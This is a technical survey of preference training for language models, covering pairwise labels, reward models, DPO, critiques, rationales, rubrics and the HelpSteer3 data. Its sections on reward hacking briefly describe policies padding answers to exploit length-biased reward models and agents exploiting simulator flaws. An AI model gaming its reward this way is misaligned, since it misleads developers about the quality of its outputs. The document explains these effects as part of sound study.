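# Critiques and Rubrics in Preference Training of Language Models

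## Pairwise labels, critiques, rationales and rubrics defined

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer, usually after the model has learned from written examples of good answers. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. This record is a pairwise label, and it does not include a reason for the choice. Developers use pairwise labels where no answer key exists, as with a poem or a piece of advice. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert's *Preference Data* gives this as a main reason why the method works.

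Many methods now add written guidance to the labels. The guidance may be a critique, which assesses a response's merits and faults; a rationale, which gives the reason for one particular preference; or a rubric, which lists criteria for checking a response. Supporters argue that one stated reason may replace many labels, and that it may lead the system that learns from the labels to judge for the right reasons. Skeptics worry that the policy, meaning the language model under training, will learn to satisfy the wording of the guidance without producing the quality it is meant to describe.

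### From a comparison to a reward

Training requires far more labels than labellers can give, so the standard practice is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the existing labels and use it to score or compare unlabelled responses. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a two-phase loop in which the reward model learns from the labels, and then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. Labellers can then label new responses, and the loop repeats.

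The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links scores to labels. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the labeller chooses A is 0.69. Training raises the probability of whichever response the labeller chose, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B, so a label for B would move the scores further than a label for A.

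Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 0.69. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no zero point, and a high score shows only that a response is better than something else, not that it is good. The data have the same limit. Lambert points out that the preferred response in a pair is often incorrect and may only be less wrong than the other. Labellers frequently also record how strong a preference is, on a scale from slightly to much better, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces those grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

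A conventional reward model outputs a bare number. A generative reward model writes out an assessment first and gives its verdict afterwards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built both kinds at NVIDIA from the same human data, so their recipe makes a convenient example. Their generative model received a prompt, one or two responses and a page of scoring guidelines. It reasoned in writing, then predicted a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking of the pair. For a pair, the reward was

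$$R = -100\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_A - G_A| - |P_B - G_B| - |P_{\text{rank}} - G_{\text{rank}}|$$

where P stands for a predicted value, G for the value from the human annotators, and I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the annotators gave A a 4 and B a 2, and the model predicted 5 and 2 with a ranking one step off. Its reward is −2.

Every reward term except the format penalty concerns the verdict. This is an outcome reward, which gives credit for a verdict that matches the human one. The model is not penalized for crediting A with a strength it lacks, as long as the verdict matches. A process reward would add credit for the quality of the critique.

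Wang and colleagues trained on these rewards with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The method samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If four answers earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training favours the answer with 6, discourages the one with 2 and has little effect on the other two. The usual version also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. If all the answers earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues were training a reward model, so their "answers" were critiques with verdicts, and they sampled eight per prompt. The same procedure is also used to train policies.

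Writing a critique before giving a verdict seems to make a reward model more accurate only if the model can already reason. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests in which a reward model has to pick the correct response from a pair, the best generative models, which write a critique first, scored 84.2% and 75.1%, against 82.4% and 73.7% for the best conventional ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the critique, but the generative models started from a model already trained in reasoning and the conventional ones did not. When both kinds started from the same ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on the whole dataset, the generative version scored 72.5% and 53.4%, and the conventional version 78.5% and 68.9%. The generative version's JudgeBench score was barely above the 50% expected from chance. Writing the critique also takes more than a hundred times as much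 computation per judgement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes it as a change of variables that makes the policy itself a classifier of preference pairs. The reasoning starts from what reinforcement learning normally maximises in this setting, namely reward minus a penalty β for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before this stage. For any reward r, the best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

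$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference, leaving only probabilities that the policy and the reference model can compute. If the policy assigns A twice the probability that the reference model does and B half, and β is 0.5, the implied probability that A is preferable is two thirds. Training adjusts the policy directly to fit such implied probabilities to the labels. Plain DPO therefore has no reward model that could take a critique as input or generate one, and guidance can affect training only through the choice of labels.

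### What the label leaves out

In an invented example, someone about to move to a town at 2,000 metres asks whether pasta will take longer to cook there. Response A opens with congratulations on the move, answers yes, gives the boiling point of water at that height as about 93 °C, and recommends a few extra minutes and a taste test. Response B is one impersonal sentence that answers no because boiling water is always at 100 °C. A labeller prefers Response A.

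Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, and A is longer, warmer and more accurate. Three different reward functions would fit this label: one that counts words, one that measures friendliness and one that checks facts. Adding more pairs in which the preferred response has all three qualities would not rule out any of these functions. They disagree only on pairs where the qualities conflict, such as a curt correct answer and a long, friendly, false one. The function that checks facts would score the first higher, and the other two would score the second higher. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* makes the general point that a binary label is ambiguous whenever a choice involves trade-offs across several attributes. Lambert adds that a single number also combines the effects of tone, format, taste, the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface.

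Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of their data and another on the multilingual part. When the right and wrong answers were both concise, the two models picked the right one at nearly the same rate, 84.6% and 84.7%. When the wrong answer was verbose and the right one concise, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The models learned from different labels, so this is not a clean example of one set of labels yielding two reward functions, but it shows that models with equal accuracy on pairs of concise answers can weight length very differently.

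The hidden weight matters once a policy trains against such a model, because it can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. Kaufmann and colleagues trace reward hacking to a reward function that does not properly reflect the task. They collect examples from games and simulations, including agents that exploit flaws in a simulator, agents that gather intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and an agent that quits a game early to avoid losing points. In preference training, a policy may similarly pad its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. The term applies to every kind of reward and does not presuppose intent.

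A flaw in the reward model may not lower the policy's benchmark score, though. Wang and colleagues trained policies against both of their models. Training against the length-biased English model raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, while training against the multilingual model raised it to 69.8. The runs differed in their prompts and number of training steps (430 against 90 at the chosen checkpoints), and Arena Hard uses a language model as judge, which may also favor long answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better quality. Lambert uses the term "objective mismatch" for the underlying problem, which is that developers fit a reward model to classify preferences correctly but want it to produce a good policy.

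### Critiques, rationales, rubrics and principles

A critique is a written assessment of the merits and faults of one response or a pair. Unlike a score, it can locate a fault. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that a low mark for factual correctness on a response of several thousand words gives little clue to where the mistake is.

In this report, "critique" always means text. Kaufmann and colleagues use the word in an older sense in their survey, where a critique is any explicit evaluation of a single piece of behaviour, often just "good" or "bad", as opposed to a comparison of several.

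A rationale is the stated reason for preferring one of two responses. A critique of a pair contains only claims about the responses, while a rationale also includes the claim that the stated reason decided the preference. That claim can be false even when every remark about the responses is true. For example, a labeller may choose response A for its friendliness, then justify the choice by correctly noting that A is more factually accurate.

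A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, for checking a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as a set of criteria for a given prompt, R(x) = {c₁, …, c_K}. Each criterion names a dimension and may describe levels of performance on it. A general principle is an instruction about quality that applies to every prompt, such as "prefer accurate answers". A set of these principles is called a constitution.

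Four questions separate these forms. The last is whether the text is descriptive, meaning it reports what a reader found, or binding, meaning it sets what a judge must look for and what counts towards the result.

| | One response or a pair | One prompt or all | Before or after seeing the responses | Descriptive or binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Either | One | After | Descriptive |
| Rationale | A pair | One | After | Descriptive |
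| Rubric | Any single response | Usually one | Usually before | Binding |
| General principle | Either | All | Before | Binding, with room for interpretation |

The pasta pair looks like this with each form of guidance beside the bare label.

| Form | Text for the pasta question |
|---|---|
| Pairwise label | A is better than B. |
| Critique of A | The response is mostly helpful. It gives the right boiling point and usable advice. It does not explain why cooler water cooks more slowly, and the congratulations add nothing to the answer. |
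| Critique of B | The response is not helpful. It treats 100 °C as the boiling point everywhere, so its answer is wrong. |
| Rationale | A is much better than B because A takes the altitude into account and B does not. |
| Rubric | States that cooking takes longer (5 points). States that water boils below 100 °C at that height (3). Gives practical advice (1). |
| General principle | Prefer the more accurate response; between equally accurate ones, prefer the shorter. |

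Under this rubric, A earns 9 points and B earns none. The rubric also applies to responses its writer never saw, so a bare "yes" would earn 5 points without anyone writing a new comment. The rationale doesn't extend to new responses in this way, but taken literally it leaves no reason to reward length or warmth, which rules out two of the three earlier reward functions. The critique of A goes further and counts A's friendliness slightly against it. The principle also favours A, but only after someone has worked out which response is accurate, which the principle doesn't help with.

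The table lists principles and rubrics separately, but Shan and Shao treat them as the same kind of object, differing in how specific they are to a prompt. In their account, a constitution is a probability distribution over possible criteria before any prompt is seen, and a rubric is what that distribution yields once the prompt is known. Criteria for a whole field, such as medical questions, fall in between. This continuum fairly describes how people write criteria in practice, though Shan and Shao warn that their probabilistic notation does not mean that every system performs exact Bayesian updating.

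### HelpSteer3

Few real datasets contain both labels and human comments. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data, and its 2025 edition, HelpSteer3, contains nearly every form in the table. The prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, and cover general requests, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response.

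Three to five annotators worked on each pair. Under Wang and colleagues' published guidelines, each annotator rated both responses on five scales (correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness) and wrote a critique of 2–10 sentences on each. The annotator then chose a preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified it in 10–50 words. Annotators could search the web but could not use language models. The guidelines also give annotators general principles for choosing a preference. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, while length and complexity normally decide only between responses that tie on everything else.

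For each pair, the researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two steps, and otherwise averaged them. This left 40,476 pairs. Agreement is high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), but this figure describes the data after outliers were removed, so it overstates how much annotators agreed at first. Pairs with an average of zero are in the release but were not used to train reward models. The companion set of critiques covers 81,642 responses. A second group of annotators rewrote 14,461 of these responses based on the critiques.

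Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the rationales to see what reasons annotators give. They found that 49.4% of rationales mention correctness, 49.5% coherence, and 31.2% length or detail. In science and engineering, 62.4% mention correctness. The keyword lists are short, so these shares are lower bounds. The share for length is surprisingly high, since length should seldom matter under the guidelines. This is probably partly because "detailed" and "comprehensive" count as length words, though an annotator may use them to mean "complete". Some annotators may also have followed their own preferences about length despite the instructions.

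*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* estimates how much the comments add to the labels by testing how well each kind of annotation predicts the majority's preference. It finds that one annotator's binary choice supplies most of the information, while scores and text add little. This is nearly true by construction, because the majority preference is made of such choices. The text does predict the strength of a preference well, providing 0.89 bits of information out of a maximum of 1.58 for a quantity with three levels. However, the guidelines require every rationale to open with a sentence of the form "Response 1 is slightly better" or "much better", so a classifier can get the strength directly from that opening. The survey's main text also states that comments explain why annotators disagree, but the appendix predicts disagreement from the two responses alone. A better-supported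 finding is that the difference between the two critiques points weakly but consistently in the same direction as the difference between the two responses (a mean cosine similarity of 0.07, against zero for shuffled data).

### Cases that test the definitions

HelpSteer3's critiques fall between comments on one response and comments on a pair. Each critique discusses a single response and is not allowed to mention the other. But Wang and colleagues let annotators review both responses before finalising either critique, to calibrate the critiques and prevent harsh remarks about minor faults. The critique of response A therefore depends partly on response B, and might have been sterner if B had been excellent.

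A second complication is that each critique has to begin with a sentence that rates the response, from "The response is not helpful" through "slightly helpful" and so on up to "perfectly helpful". Anyone who gives both critiques to a reward model and reports its accuracy needs to check whether the model used the reasons or only compared the two opening sentences.

Suppose someone splits the critique of B into two yes-or-no questions: does the response give the boiling point for 2,000 metres, and does it offer advice? If the questions only record what was wrong with B, they are still a critique, written as a list. They become a rubric once a judge applies them to other responses and uses the total to set each score. The list loses some information, because the original comment made clear that the wrong temperature was the serious fault and the two questions do not. Shan and Shao likewise describe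 binary checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and free text as expressive but hard to turn into a number.

Weights can restore the emphasis, and an example in the HelpSteer3 guidelines shows why they are needed. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the football tournament that Spain won in Berlin on 14 July. One response names Spain but gets the day and city wrong, while the other names England but gets both right. A rubric with three equally weighted criteria would give the England answer two points and the Spain answer one. The guidelines instruct annotators to prefer the Spain answer because the user asked about the winner.

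A rubric written after reading both answers is still a rubric, as long as its criteria can apply to any response to the prompt. Shan and Shao list this practice as contrastive rubric generation, though the rubric generator in their formal scheme receives only the prompt, the field and the language. Reading the answers first can tie a criterion to the wording of one of them. A writer who has just read response A might include the criterion "gives the boiling point as 93 °C". A later response that correctly puts it at seven degrees below the sea-level value would then fail only because A expressed the same temperature differently. But a writer who has seen real answers knows which mistakes occur, while a rubric drafted in advance may test for faults that no response has.

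Edits don't fit any of these four forms. An annotator who rewrites response B shows what a better answer looks like without giving a reason. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* classifies edits as prescriptive feedback, in contrast to descriptive comments. A rubric is binding in the sense above, but it doesn't prescribe any particular text. An edit and its original also form a new preference pair, which carries only a pairwise label.

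### Where guidance can enter

The same text can do quite different work depending on who or what receives it. Preference training has five places for it.

1. The labeller reads it before choosing. The ranked considerations in the HelpSteer3 guidelines are an example, and a critique of each response could serve in the same way. The guidance then affects training only through the labels it changes.

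2. The reward model reads it as part of its input, next to the responses. The generative model of Wang and colleagues received the scoring guidelines like this. If the text is specific to each response, somebody or something has to supply it every time the reward model scores.

3. A model learns to produce it. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the HelpSteer3 critiques. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* sets such imitation apart from methods in which a reward model reasons in writing on the way to a score and has no human text to copy.

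4. It earns a process reward. The generative reward model writes a critique and receives credit for how good the critique is, for instance for how well it matches a human one, on top of the credit for the verdict. In terms of the reward formula above, this means an extra term that depends on the text.

5. It supplies the policy's reward. A judge, meaning the model that applies the rubric, checks each of the policy's responses against the criteria, and the result, in the simplest case a weighted total, is what reinforcement learning maximises.

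Critiques can also improve responses without any training of the policy. Wang and colleagues collected theirs mainly for a system that runs at inference time, in which one model answers, a second critiques the answer and a third rewrites it. This system raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 74.8. To test whether the critiques mattered, the researchers used a stronger first model and tried a rewriting model trained on the same edits without the critiques. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 with critiques and 85.0 with no rewriting. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, rewriting scored higher without critiques (67.4) than with them (64.4). The Arena Hard scores have margins of about ±1.5 points, so the advantage on hard questions is plausible but uncertain. The researchers also noticed that many machine-written critiques described a response without suggesting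 any improvement, and that about two in ten were useful to the rewriter.

The five places differ in how strongly training optimizes against the wording. A labeller may apply a vague criterion sensibly, and the policy is never trained directly on the criterion. When a rubric is the reward, training pushes the policy toward whatever the judge scores highly, including responses that fit a reading of a criterion its writer did not foresee. A process reward applies the same pressure to the reward model, which can learn to write critiques that score well without judging any better.

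## Why a stated reason could replace many labels

The case for collecting reasons is mostly a case about sample efficiency, which means how few labelled examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. A pairwise label has two possible values, so it can never carry more than one bit of information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn from human comparisons, treats this as a serious limitation because human answers are expensive to collect. A sentence of explanation can carry far more than one bit. The argument that it could stand in for many labels has four premises:

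1. A stated reason identifies which difference between the responses decided the preference.
2. The learner can use that information, meaning it can connect the words to something it can measure in new responses.
3. The reason is true of the judgement: the named difference really did decide it.
4. The reason costs less to collect than the labels it replaces.

The first three premises support a claim about sample efficiency. The claim that reasons save money or annotator time also requires the fourth.

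### One deciding feature out of eight

Suppose responses differ in eight features, such as accuracy, length and warmth, and a labeller always prefers the response that does better on one particular feature, regardless of the other seven. The learner is given that one feature decides the label, but not which one. In a well-chosen first pair, four features favour response A and the other four favour B. If the labeller picks A, only the first four remain possible. A second pair narrows those to two, and a third identifies the feature. Each label can at best halve the possibilities, so eight features require three labels. If the labeller adds "because it is more accurate" to the first label, the other two are unnecessary.

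Saving two labels is a modest gain, and it grows slowly with the number of features, since ten well-chosen labels can identify the right feature out of 1,024. But developers seldom have pairs that split the candidates evenly. If each feature favours A or B at random, finding the right one out of eight takes 4.2 labels on average, and about seven for a 95% chance of success. Features may also occur together, as length, warmth and accuracy did in the pasta example. A single true reason can then identify the right feature, which no number of similar pairs could do.

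Noise increases the advantage of reasons over labels, at least if it affects both equally. Suppose labellers choose the wrong response 20% of the time. Each label then carries only 0.28 bits, so it takes about eleven labels to supply the three bits that identify one feature in eight. If labellers also name the wrong feature 20% of the time, picking at random among the other seven, the named feature still carries 1.7 bits, about as much as six of the noisy labels.

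A stated reason may have less of an advantage over labels when several features matter. If three of the eight features together determine the preference, there are 56 possible sets of three. A labeller who mentions only one of the three narrows these to 21, a gain of 1.4 bits, which is not much more than a perfect label could give. Mentioning all three would identify the set, but the learner would still have to find out how the labeller weighs them against each other.

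A wrong reason can do more damage than a missing one. If a labeller prefers a response for its warmth but cites its accuracy, a learner that treats every stated reason as true will rule out the correct explanation after that one example. A learner that treats reasons as fallible evidence can recover from random errors, because they don't consistently favour one wrong feature. It has much more trouble with a labeller who always chooses the warmer response and always cites accuracy, since this looks like consistent evidence for the wrong feature. The mismatch would show only in pairs where warmth and accuracy conflict, such as a curt true answer and a friendly false one, and the learner would have to give the label more weight than the reason.

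### Asking which feature decided

The experiment closest to this argument comes from robotics. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, so the task was to find the weights. They showed a user two simulated trajectories and asked which was better. In the richer version, they also asked which feature was most responsible for the preference.

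The learner assigned a probability to each candidate set of weights θ and updated it after every answer. For the feature question, the update used

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta_i|}}$$

where Δ_f is the difference between the trajectories in feature f, θ_f is the weight of that feature, and β expresses how reliably people name the right one. If the reward had only two features, and they contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to the difference between the trajectories, a user with β = 2.5 would name the first 73% of the time. An answer therefore shifts the probabilities and doesn't eliminate anything outright.

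Basu and colleagues first simulated users with 20 different true reward functions and gave the learner up to 40 queries. Both the version that asked the feature question and the comparison-only version chose the queries they expected to rule out the most candidates, so the comparison-only version was a fairly strong baseline. With perfect answers, the learner that asked the feature question gave the true weights a higher probability and produced driving that lost less of the true reward. Its best guess was also closer to the true weights, though that difference was smaller (p = 0.02). The advantage held when answers were noisy, over 100 runs per reward function.

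It is harder to tell how much of the noisy result comes from the reasons themselves. Basu and colleagues set a separate noise level for each version of the simulation, based on a pilot with a few real users, who chose between trajectories far more reliably when they also had to name a feature. The reliability coefficient was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. For a reward difference of 0.5, this means users would choose correctly 94% of the time instead of 69%. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better labels. The labels may have been better because the version with the feature question tended to select pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

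Basu and colleagues also varied how often the simulated users named the right feature, while keeping their comparisons perfect. As the naming became random, the results worsened towards those from comparisons alone, so random reasons added almost nothing but did no serious harm. The simulation did not include users who consistently name the wrong feature, which is the more worrying case.

In a test with one true reward function, letting users answer "I don't know" to the feature question raised the probability on weights close to the truth from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 queries. But when the researchers built this option into the learner's model of the user, so that the learner could avoid questions users would skip, the figure fell to 0.23. They suspected that this change interacted badly with the rule for choosing queries.

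Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 queries of each type. When shown the trajectories that the two learned rewards produced in ten new situations, they preferred the one from the richer queries 74% of the time. Most said answering the feature question was useful and even improved their comparisons. This is decent evidence for the first three premises in a setting with few, easily named features. It provides little evidence about the fourth, because Basu and colleagues matched the two conditions by number of queries. Twenty rich queries require up to 40 answers, and the study doesn't report answer times.

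### What an unmentioned feature implies

A labeller who says that colour decided a choice between two mushrooms also suggests that size, shape and smell did not. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create more training data, by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the label. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the labeller mentions only colour, each of the other five can be swapped or left alone. This gives 32 combinations, which are the original pair and 31 new ones. If the labeller mentions three features, there are seven new pairs, and if the labeller mentions all six, there are none.

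The training loss weighted two terms equally. One was the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on the preferred mushroom, and the other applied the same penalty to each feature separately, using answers to questions such as "which colour do you prefer?". In simulations with six features, the method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons to reach an accurate reward. Either addition helped by itself, and the two together worked best. The gains were largest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the number of swapped pairs.

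Basu and colleagues asked for the feature most responsible for a preference, but the swap used by Peng and colleagues assumes that the unmentioned features played no part at all. Suppose accuracy contributes 1.0 to a preference for response A, length 0.6 and warmth 0.5. "Accuracy" correctly answers Basu and colleagues' question. But if the learner swaps length and warmth between the responses, A's advantage becomes 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the label preferring A is false for the new pair. Because the procedure turns one reason into 31 labels, an incomplete reason can produce many errors.

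It also depends heavily on the second premise. Changing a mushroom's colour is easy in a simulator, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping a property such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult. For the pasta pair, someone would have to write a curt version of the correct answer and a friendly version of the wrong one without changing anything else. Their flight-booking experiment came a little closer to ordinary language. Real people had described what they wanted from a flight, sometimes confusingly, and GPT-4 picked the relevant features for each description from a set of eight. The method still beat plain comparisons on average over 20 reward functions, but the features were measurable things such as price and number of stops.

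Peng and colleagues repeated the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and again got better rewards from the explained comparisons. Each participant received a reward function, learned to calculate scores from it, and answered based on those scores rather than personal taste. Because participants could read the reason off the function, the experiment nearly guarantees the third premise instead of testing it.

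### How large the saving can be in theory

Some results in learning theory show that a reason can help a learner much more than the eight-feature example suggests. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that classifies examples one at a time. For each new example, the learner predicts a label and cites an earlier example with that label as its justification. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the right label and a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, if the learner mistakes a horse for a zebra, the teacher points out that the new animal has no stripes. Dasgupta and colleagues prove limits on the number of mistakes that depend on the complexity of the concept and not on the number of features, which could be infinite.

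Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, extend the analysis to any set of possible teachers. They construct a problem in which the best learner makes at most one mistake with feature feedback, while no learner using labels alone can guarantee a finite limit on its mistakes. They also show how to turn any ordinary labelling problem into one with feature feedback that is no easier, by having the teacher name unhelpful features. A stated reason therefore does not always reduce mistakes, and the size of any reduction depends on which features the teacher names.

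*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. If the only feedback is whether the entire solution is correct, the difficulty grows as S to the power L. If the feedback also identifies the first wrong step, it grows as S times L, and if it corrects that step, only as L. For five steps with ten options each, these are 100,000, 50 and 5, up to constant factors. The difficulty falls because the learner can fix one step at a time instead of searching all combinations. All-or-nothing feedback is an especially poor baseline, however. The gap between pairwise labels and explanations would be smaller if the labeller preferred whichever of two attempts got further before its first error, because that preference shows partial progress.

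These guarantees assume versions of the second and third premises. Xu and colleagues require that the learner can check a hypothesis against the feedback and that the true hypothesis fits the feedback best on average, so their method tolerates occasional errors but not a consistent bias towards a false explanation. In feature feedback, even rare errors can weaken the guarantee substantially. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) provides algorithms for a teacher who sometimes breaks the rules, but in the worst case the limit on mistakes grows with the square of the number of violations, according to *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022). The later paper obtains better limits under a more restricted form of feedback.

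Bar Oz and colleagues show that this sensitivity to errors is partly unavoidable. In ordinary online learning, if a problem is learnable when every label is correct, there is a method whose excess mistakes per round shrink towards zero even when some labels are wrong. No such general method exists for feature feedback, although some classes of teacher do allow one. These results concern the labelling of single examples, so they apply to preferences only by analogy. They suggest that a method may save many labels when the reasons are perfect but fail when the reasons are slightly faulty.

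### Rationale-enriched DPO

The robotics methods rely on a fixed list of features, which language models don't have. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, avoid the list by training the policy to write the rationale itself. They start from the joint probability of a preference and its rationale, which equals the probability of the preference times the probability of the rationale given that preference. DPO already supplies the first factor, and the policy's own probability of writing the text supplies the second. Their loss is

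$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) + \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\right]$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, r the rationale and γ the weight of the new term, which was 2 in the main experiments. The first term is ordinary DPO. The second trains the policy to write the given rationale when shown the prompt, both responses and which one won. The loss does not use the rationale to score either response. The two terms interact only through the parameters they share, so the second term helps only if learning to explain preferences also improves the policy's answers.

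Just and colleagues support the method with two theoretical results. One measures how much a rationale reveals about the label beyond what the prompt and responses already show. It reduces the rationale to a signal that favors one response or the other. A random signal provides no information, and a signal that always matches the label removes all remaining uncertainty. For example, if response A has a 0.7 probability of winning given only the prompt and responses, a perfect signal provides 0.88 bits of information, and a signal that is right 80% of the time provides 0.24 bits.

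The argument about replacing labels depends instead on how much the reason adds once the label is known. The training set already contains the label, so a rationale consisting only of "A is better" would get the maximum score on the previous measure but add no information. In the eight-feature example, the useful information is which feature decided the label.

The second result bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. Write Z for the label, R for the rationale, S for the prompt with its two responses, θ for the trained model's parameters and n for the number of pairs. I(a; b) stands for the information that a and b share, and σ limits how widely the loss can vary. The bounds are

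$$\text{with rationales: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta_1\big)} \qquad \text{without: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)}$$

If the bracket were three times as large without rationales as with them, the same guarantee would take three times as many pairs. The result holds only under two conditions. First, the rationale and the label must nearly determine each other, with η₁ limiting how much the rationale can vary once the label is fixed. Second, the parameters must retain almost nothing about the prompts and responses beyond what the labels and rationales contain, with δ limiting how much extra they retain. Just and colleagues only partly justify the second condition.

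The first condition fits badly with the idea that reasons are informative. If different pairs turn on different features and annotators name each of eight equally often, the rationale still varies by three bits once the label is known, and the bound penalises all three. The bound therefore favours rationales that repeat the same few points. A small upper bound also doesn't prove a small error. The researchers do not estimate the quantities in the brackets, so the theory does not predict any particular saving in labels.

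A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns a model that predicts the label from the prompt, the responses and the rationale, so it assumes that new examples also come with rationales. A policy in use has only the prompt, and a reward model scoring a new pair normally has no rationale either. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these uses. A model that took the label from the rationale and ignored both responses would satisfy the second condition perfectly, but would be useless without the rationale. The theorem also doesn't match the training loss, in which the policy learns to produce the rationale from the label rather than the reverse.

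Just and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with and without rationales, on up to 12,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. The same Mistral model had written the rationales after seeing which response was preferred. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 512 test prompts with those of a model trained only to imitate the preferred responses. On Orca, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of around 60% after 9,000 pairs. DPO with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%. The claim that rationales can cut the data needed by up to a factor of three comes from this result.

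The judge's instructions make that figure hard to interpret. GPT-4o was told to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" response, and on Orca the rationale-trained policy's answers averaged 364 in length, against 2,021 for plain DPO. Many of the rationales praised concise, direct answers, so the policy may have learned within 3,000 pairs to write the short answers that the judge was told to reward. The rationales would then have shown the policy what matters, but that is much narrower than learning preferences in general from a third of the data. Two other checks suggest that rationales did more than shorten answers. They also raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, was slightly higher than with plain DPO (35.7% against 34.9% for the Orca models, 33.1% against 31.5% for UltraFeedback). Neither check varied the amount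 of data, so they don't confirm the threefold reduction in data.

The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the originals. A policy trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%. General rationales led to faster progress than detailed ones, probably because points such as clarity and concision recur across examples. Rationales did not always help. For the Zephyr model, training with detailed rationales roughly tied with plain DPO.

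An explanation can be relevant without giving the real reason for a judgement. The Mistral model wrote plausible explanations for choices that other people or models had made, and the experiment could not show whether the real reasons were different. The results support training on sensible machine-written explanations, but leave open whether the people or models that chose the labels could supply better ones.

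### What a reason costs

Whether writing a reason saves time depends on how long it takes compared with reading the responses and choosing one. If a bare label takes time t and the reason adds time w, an explained label saves time when it replaces more than 1 + w/t bare labels. If an annotator spends three minutes comparing two long responses and two more explaining the choice, the explained label has to replace more than about 1.7 bare ones. If two short responses take 20 seconds to compare and the choice takes a minute to explain, it has to replace more than four. The next section discusses an estimate that one critique is worth about 40 pairs. If that held for human critiques of ordinary quality, explained labels would save a lot of time in both cases.

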